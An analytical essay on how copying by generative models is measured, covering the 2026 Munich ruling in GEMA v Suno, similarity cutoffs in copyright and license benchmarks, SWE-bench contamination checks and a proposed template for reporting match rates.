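On July 31, 2026, a Munich court ruled largely in favor of GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The ruling is not final. Suno did not dispute that its training data included the six songs in the case. This settled the question of access, which a plaintiff in the United States would have to prove.

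According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered each song's prompt between 4 and 176 times, 338 times in all, and submitted one output per song. GEMA acknowledged choosing the output that showed the infringement most strikingly, and said the other prompts had produced infringing music too.

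Choosing the most similar of many outputs matters if chance could explain the similarity. Suno's generator makes two recordings per prompt. The last column of the table gives the probability that at least one recording would sound as close to the original as the output GEMA submitted, assuming that an independently composed setting of the lyrics has one chance in 100 of doing so.

| Song | Identical prompts | Recordings | Probability of at least one such match |
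|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 | 97% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 | 92% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 | 25% |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 | 21% |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 | 15% |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus only) | 4 | 8 | 8% |

If the chance were one in a million, the figure for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" would be 0.04%. Selection is therefore harmless when a match is long and unusual enough, and the case against chance depends on how unlikely the matches were.

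### The court's own analysis

The judges played all the songs and outputs at the hearing and read reports by experts the two sides had hired. They refused to appoint their own expert because they considered themselves listeners reasonably familiar with music.

Part of the judges' analysis resembles the filtering in *Altai*. German law does not protect simple note sequences and other musical common property, so the judges compared the songs with older music that Suno had pointed to. They found that part of the verse of "Rasputin" clearly resembles a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim", but that the songwriters had joined it to a chorus the folk song lacks. They treated the riff in "Mambo No. 5", which goes back to a 1949 recording by Pérez Prado, as generic, and based protection on the newly written vocal part. These findings also matter for derivation, because an output that resembles "Rasputin"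 only where "Rasputin" resembles the folk song might have come from another version of the folk song.

The judges then compared the outputs with the originals. According to PPC Land, they discussed alternating bass figures and a minor sixth that replaces a major sixth, and concluded that such changes do not break the audible connection. The judges counted a song as memorized if the output reproduced it recognizably, and did not claim that any output was an exact copy. This standard is looser than Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which requires a near-exact copy, although the court cites their paper.

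Listening is less reliable here because GEMA had supplied the original lyrics, so each output had the same words as the song it was supposed to resemble. Shared words can make two recordings sound more alike than their melodies are. Comparing only the melodies, as Yuan and colleagues did with piano versions in their listening test, would have avoided this.

### Whether the prompts caused the likeness

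Suno argued that GEMA's prompts had produced the resemblance. It said the syllable count, stresses and punctuation of the lyrics determine the rhythm and the outline of the melody. It described the 338 prompts as a targeted effort over several months to make the model reproduce the originals.

The court answered that lyrics influence how long some notes last and where the stresses fall, but do not determine pitches, intervals, chords or tempo. A composer can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. Repeating a prompt did not steer the model either, because the prompt and the model's parameters stayed the same each time. Suno had not argued that the matches arose by chance, and the court ruled chance out because the matches were long and complex and the prompts were open.

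The court's argument is sound for melody and harmony, but weaker for rhythm, where Suno has a point. It also shows only that identical prompts leave each attempt unchanged, and does not address the effect of choosing among hundreds of attempts. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the finding that the prompts were simple and open-ended will probably be a focus of any appeal.

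Someone could settle much of this by giving the same lyrics, titles and styles to a music model that had not been trained on the six songs and comparing the melodies. If the lyrics dictated the music, that model would produce similar tunes. Suno asked the court for an expert opinion on whether its model had memorized the songs, but the court refused, partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation of how the outputs arose.

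Suno came close to conceding derivation. It told the court that a model learns statistical links between details such as a song's title or lyrics and its musical features, and that a prompt with rare details leads to music with mostly similar features. By that account, the prompt can trigger the resemblance only because the model trained on the song. The parties mainly disagreed about whether the parameters therefore contain a copy and who is responsible for the output.

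PPC Land reports that the number of prompts also led the court to reject GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because a user who might need up to 176 attempts cannot get a song at a time of their choosing. The court did not consider repeatability necessary for finding a copy inside the model. Lemley and Cooper, by contrast, tentatively expect US courts to find a copy in a model only where extraction is straightforward.

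### The earlier ruling on lyrics

GEMA had won a similar case against OpenAI in November 2025, and OpenAI's appeal is pending. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* notes that the OpenAI case was about song lyrics, while the Suno case was about compositions. Matching lyrics were evidence against OpenAI because ChatGPT had produced them. They would not have been evidence against Suno, because GEMA had included the lyrics in its prompt.

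The court reasoned about chance in almost the same way in the OpenAI and Suno rulings. PwC's *LG München* reports that in the OpenAI case the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex. In the corresponding sentence of the Suno judgment, the court also ruled out chance as the cause of the reproduction "der Liedtexte" (of the lyrics), although GEMA had typed in the lyrics itself. The phrase was probably left over from the earlier ruling.

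Arguing from similarity is easier to justify for text, where a long verbatim match in unusual wording is almost never a coincidence. When a generated melody differs from the original in some notes, someone has to judge how many differences to allow and how common the shared patterns are in pop music, and the Munich court did so by ear.

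## Similarity scores in model evaluations

The Munich judges could decide song by song how many changed notes to allow, but an evaluator who checks thousands of outputs needs a fixed cutoff that turns each similarity score into a pass or a fail. The reported rate of copying then depends heavily on the cutoff and on how the evaluator chose it.

### Copied sentences and copied plots

*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tests how often language models reproduce modern novels. To measure literal copying, it gives a model 200 words from one of 16 novels and compares the continuation with the book's next 50 words. A ROUGE-L score above 0.8 counts as copying. The cutoff is cautious, though the paper reports no experiment to support it. Most continuations scored low and a few scored very high, so a slightly different cutoff would probably change the results little.

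One test of non-literal copying uses 118 novels that have CliffsNotes study guides. GPT-4 lists about twenty main events from each guide's plot summary. The tested model then receives the beginning of a story based on one of the events and has to write an original story. Another language model checks which of the listed events occur in the story, and a simple search looks for the characters' names. A story counts as copied if it contains more than five of the events, or more than three characters whom the prompt did not name.

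| Model | Literal copying | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with a copy filter | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The filter in the fourth row rejects any token that would complete a run of words from the protected books. It nearly eliminated literal copying but left the rates of plot and character copying unchanged. The filtered model would therefore pass an evaluation that reported only ROUGE-L.

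Chen and colleagues do not explain why they set the cutoffs at five events and three characters, and they did not test them on a model that had never seen the novels. Human annotators confirmed only 68% of the events that the event checker reported. That figure and the checker's other published error rates imply that it wrongly reports about one in ten of the events that a story lacks. A typical list has 19 events, so the checker would wrongly report about two in an unrelated story. If these mistakes were independent, it would wrongly report more than five events in about 1% of unrelated stories. The real rate must be lower for models that write like Llama 2 7B, since only 0.2% of its stories passed the cutoff. The cutoff of five events therefore seems to work reasonably well.

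The character cutoff is easier to pass by accident because a first name alone counts as a match. A model can also learn the characters and plot of a famous novel from study guides, reviews and film summaries, so a high score on either non-literal measure is evidence that the story derives from the novel or from material about it, but doesn't show which.

### A rule meant to exclude coincidence

In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that reproduce open-source code also name the right license. They first had to decide when a match was too close to be independent creation, so they looked for a measurable version of the legal idea of striking similarity. They tested their cutoff on code that the model had not seen.

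They used WizardCoder, a model whose training data is public. They drew 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 from projects that it left out. WizardCoder received the start of each file, the function's first line and its description, and wrote the body. Its versions of the training functions were generally closer to the originals, but a few of its versions of the unseen functions reached a text similarity of 1. Text similarity alone could not exclude independent creation, so Xu and colleagues settled on four conditions:

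1. The original function body has more than 10 lines.
2. Its cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decision points plus one, is above 3.
3. The highest of three text scores (BLEU, Jaccard similarity and edit similarity) is above 0.6.
4. The two versions share at least one identical comment.

Under this rule, 24 of the training functions counted as copied and none of the unseen ones did. Xu and colleagues then repeated the test on 20,000 new functions with WizardCoder and a second model, Poro. The rule flagged 33 outputs, all from training functions.

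There were no false alarms among 10,000 unseen functions, so the false positive rate is probably below 0.03%, because zero events in n trials gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. But many of those functions were too short or simple to meet the first two conditions, whatever the model wrote. If only a third could have met them, the limit rises to about 0.09%.

The unseen functions were also an easy test, because the researchers discarded every candidate that resembled a training function to make sure WizardCoder had not trained on it. This removed the commonplace functions that many programmers write the same way, which are the ones a model is most likely to match without copying. Using functions published after the model's training data ended would avoid that problem.

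Five developers and three lawyers also reviewed the 33 flagged pairs, and on average they ruled out independent creation for 32. They saw no pairs that the rule had rejected, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have recognized independent creation when it had occurred.

Another limit of the rule is that it excludes coincidence but not a common source. In one flagged pair, the two versions share six comments and almost all of their variable names, so they cannot have been written independently. But the comments come from Google's sample program for reading a spreadsheet, which many projects have pasted in. The rule also did not flag an output with a BLEU score of 0.88, because the original was too simple and the versions had no comment in common. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule probably misses many copies.

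### One function can decide the score

The benchmark has 4,187 functions from files that state their license and occur in at least 16 projects. Each of 14 models completed every function once. When an output met the four conditions, the researchers asked the model for the license.

| Model | Outputs that met the rule | Permissive licenses named correctly | Copyleft licenses named correctly | LiCo score |
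|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 | 0.571 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 | 0.385 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 | 0.142 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 (0.02%) | 0 of 1 | No cases | 0.714 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0 | No cases | No cases | 1 |

The last column combines the results into a single figure:

LiCo = [(1 − N) + 2 × P + 4 × C] / 7

N is the share of functions that met the rule, P is the accuracy on permissive licenses, and C is the accuracy on copyleft licenses. A model with no cases of one license type gets the maximum score for that type.

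Since N never exceeded 2.2%, the amount of copying could change the score by only about 0.003. The copyleft term counts for more than half of the total, and it is computed from at most six functions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had a single copyleft match and got that function's license wrong. If it had not reproduced the function, its score would have been 0.713 instead of 0.142. Its low score still reflects a failure, since it named none of the 37 licenses, but the ranking of models by this score is close to arbitrary.

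The rate also depends on the corpus. LiCoEval compares each output with one function. The talk abstract *LLM-generated code and open source license compliance* (Sessionize) calls this a limitation and describes follow-up work that searched a collection 35 times larger. A larger collection contains more of the real sources but also makes accidental matches more likely, so the false positive rate has to be measured again.

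### Asking ChatGPT for original code

Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, used JPlag to compare GPT-4 Turbo's code with Java methods from 146 popular copyleft projects. They gave the model a method's first line and description, collected five versions, and treated a JPlag score above 0.7 as suspicious. They chose that threshold after inspecting a selection of outputs that scored between 0.45 and 0.95, because most outputs above 0.7 looked copied and few below it did.

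Of 6,917 methods, 1.48% had an average score above the cutoff, and the best of the five versions exceeded it for 3.35%. When the prompt also included the rest of the class (the unit of Java code that contains the method), the figures rose to 9.73% and 19.50%. Colombo and colleagues warn that accepting copied code could therefore lead to more copying.

Surrounding code also shows which variables and helper functions to use, so even a model that had never seen the project would write something closer to the original when given that code. The study tested no methods that the model hadn't seen, so its results don't show how much closer. Its example of a suspicious match is a method that counts bribes in a queue and prints "Too chaotic". The method solves a well-known HackerRank exercise that requires this exact message, so both versions probably come from the exercise and its many published solutions.

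The researchers then took 233 methods for which at least one version had scored above 0.9 and had the model write them again, telling it not to copy any known implementation. The scores did not change significantly (p = 0.43 for the averages and 0.98 for the maximums). This result is fairly convincing because methods chosen for unusually high scores would tend to score lower on a second attempt even without a new instruction.

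Instructions not to copy have had mixed effects elsewhere. In CopyBench, they made almost no difference for Llama 3 70B, but that version was not instruction-tuned. All three copying rates fell by more than a quarter for an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 70B. The web-overlap study of everyday answers found a larger drop for prose. The instructions may reduce copying less in code because there are fewer other ways to write it.

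### Newer models, same cutoffs

All the models in these three studies are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, leading vendors now release new flagship models every few months. The rates above are therefore not estimates for current models, but the methods and their weaknesses still apply.

More recent work has made some progress by reporting results for several cutoffs. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* does this for its behavior cutoff, though it took its BLEU cutoff from earlier research. Moumoula and colleagues did it for JPlag. When they lowered the cutoff from 25% to 15%, the number of ground-up rewrites below it fell from 42 to 29, out of 54. The number of agent-project combinations in which identical runs got different verdicts rose from 7 to 12, out of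 18.

The verdict on a rewrite also depended on when its code was scored. While the agents repaired their code to pass the tests, 18 of the 54 rewrites crossed the 25% threshold, 11 downward and 7 upward.

At least three JPlag cutoffs are in use. Colombo and colleagues require 70% before they suspect copying in a single method, Moumoula and colleagues treat a whole project below 25% as dissimilar, and chardet's maintainer offered 1.3% as proof of independence. No study has calibrated any of these on independent programs for the same task. The hand-written controls in the rewriting experiment cannot be used for this calibration, because the researchers accepted a control only if it scored exactly 0%.

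### Recalled or solved

Similarity also matters when evaluators check whether a good test score came from skill or from memory. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report or feature request and the code as it was at the time, and hidden tests check its change. The human-written fix is public, so it may be in the model's training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. One reason was faulty tests, as reviewers found serious problems in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed. The other was that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks.

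OpenAI searched for such cases automatically. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the reference fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get that information out of a target model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash). A judge model rated each answer for contamination. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much to the target, and people reviewed these cases. The three published examples vary in strength as evidence of contamination.

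GPT-5.2 received a task's ID and a hint that Django, a web framework, should not query its database when the username is missing. It produced the two lines that the real fix adds, which stop the function early if the username or password is missing. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function, before the step that looks for a username under another name, so some valid logins would fail.

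A fix this short can easily match by chance, since it contains about nine words and the hint supplies the main idea. If a competent programmer had a 90% chance of choosing each word, the whole fix would match in 0.9^9, or 39%, of attempts. Searching 500 tasks with 15 turns each would find some matches even in a model that had never seen the fixes. The mention of the password is better evidence than the rest because the hint did not require it.

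Gemini's example is an even smaller change that replaces one symbol in a pattern for valid usernames. Anyone who knew the problem would probably make the same change, since it is the usual fix in Python. But according to OpenAI, the model described the right problem after receiving only the task's ID. The problem can't be inferred from the ID, so this is strong evidence of memorization even though the matching code is tiny.

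Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word, which can't be a coincidence. However, the fix had deleted those lines, so every earlier copy of Astropy contained them, and the prompt described the change. The match shows that the model had memorized Astropy's old code, but not necessarily the solution.

OpenAI does not report what the same procedure finds for bugs fixed after the models' training ended. But it applied the procedure to SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it now recommends, and found fewer and milder cases of copying, none of which reproduced a complete fix. So the procedure does not find copying everywhere. SWE-bench Pro would be a better control if the fixes in the two benchmarks were equally long, since longer fixes are harder to reproduce in full.

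Some tests give evidence of recall that is separate from similarity scores. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. A model that passes has either guessed the name or seen it before.

A computer check of OpenAI's sphere-packing proof would show that the proof is correct, but like a passing test, it would not show whether the model worked out the key argument or recalled it.

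### What system cards report

Some developers still report scores on the older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The scores R&D World (2026) compiled in June include 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 but no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. *Beyond Passing Tests* finds that recent system cards report newer tests, including SWE-bench Pro. Some SWE-bench Pro tasks are not public, so a model's score on the public tasks can be compared with its score on the others.

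Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview kept SWE-bench and tried to measure the effect of memorization. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an outside summary, a Claude model compared each generated fix with the reference and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the fix was memorized. It looked for identical code and distinctive comments and discounted any overlap that a competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then varied the cutoff for this probability across its whole range. *Section 6* of the same summary reports that Mythos Preview stayed ahead of the other models at every cutoff. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images, because Anthropic could not resolve its contamination.

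Varying the cutoff is a good response to the objection that it was chosen to favor a result. It supports the ranking more than the score, because a judge that looks for matching text will miss solutions that a model recalled and rewrote. The judge's error rate also needs to be measured, which could be done by testing it on fixes written by people who had not seen the reference.

This analysis concerns test scores and does not measure the regurgitation rate, which is how often the model reproduces books, lyrics or licensed code for users. OpenAI's counts of regurgitation in ChatGPT conversations come from its court briefs. The gap between those counts and Microsoft's showed that a system card reporting such a rate would need to define what counts as a match.

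### A reporting template

The table fills in the necessary fields for one published result, LiCoEval's rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Field | What to report | LiCoEval's result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What the score compares, and what the prompt contained | Text similarity and shared comments, after a prompt with the start of the file, the function's first line and its description |
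| Threshold | The cutoff, and the data used to set it | The four conditions, set on 20,000 functions completed by WizardCoder |
| Corpus searched | Its size, contents and date | 4,187 Python functions from a 2021 archive, each in 16 or more projects; each output compared only with its own original |
| Independent baseline | Similar material that the model cannot have copied | 10,000 other functions absent from the training data of WizardCoder and Poro; not run on Claude |
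| Number of samples | Outputs per prompt, total, and how the evaluator chose among them | One per function, all counted |
| False positive rate | Flags on the baseline, with an upper limit | None in 10,000 for either model; below 0.03%, or 0.09% if a third of the functions could meet the rule |
| Result | The rate with its margin of error | 84 of 4,187, or 2.0% (95% interval 1.6% to 2.5%) |

At a false positive rate of 0.09%, about four of the 4,187 outputs would meet the rule by chance. Claude's 84 matches are far above that, while Llama 3 8B's single match is not distinguishable from zero. The baseline is the weak point, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a much better programmer than WizardCoder and may therefore arrive at the original code more often without having seen it. Running Claude on functions published after its training ended would show whether this explains its matches.

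The number of samples limits what an evaluator can conclude from finding no matches. If a model produces no matches in 300 attempts, its true match rate could still be 1%, and claiming a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 attempts without a match. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

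Evaluators who generate several outputs per prompt should report all the scores and how they chose the one they published. In the copyleft study, using the best of five versions instead of the average more than doubled the rate.
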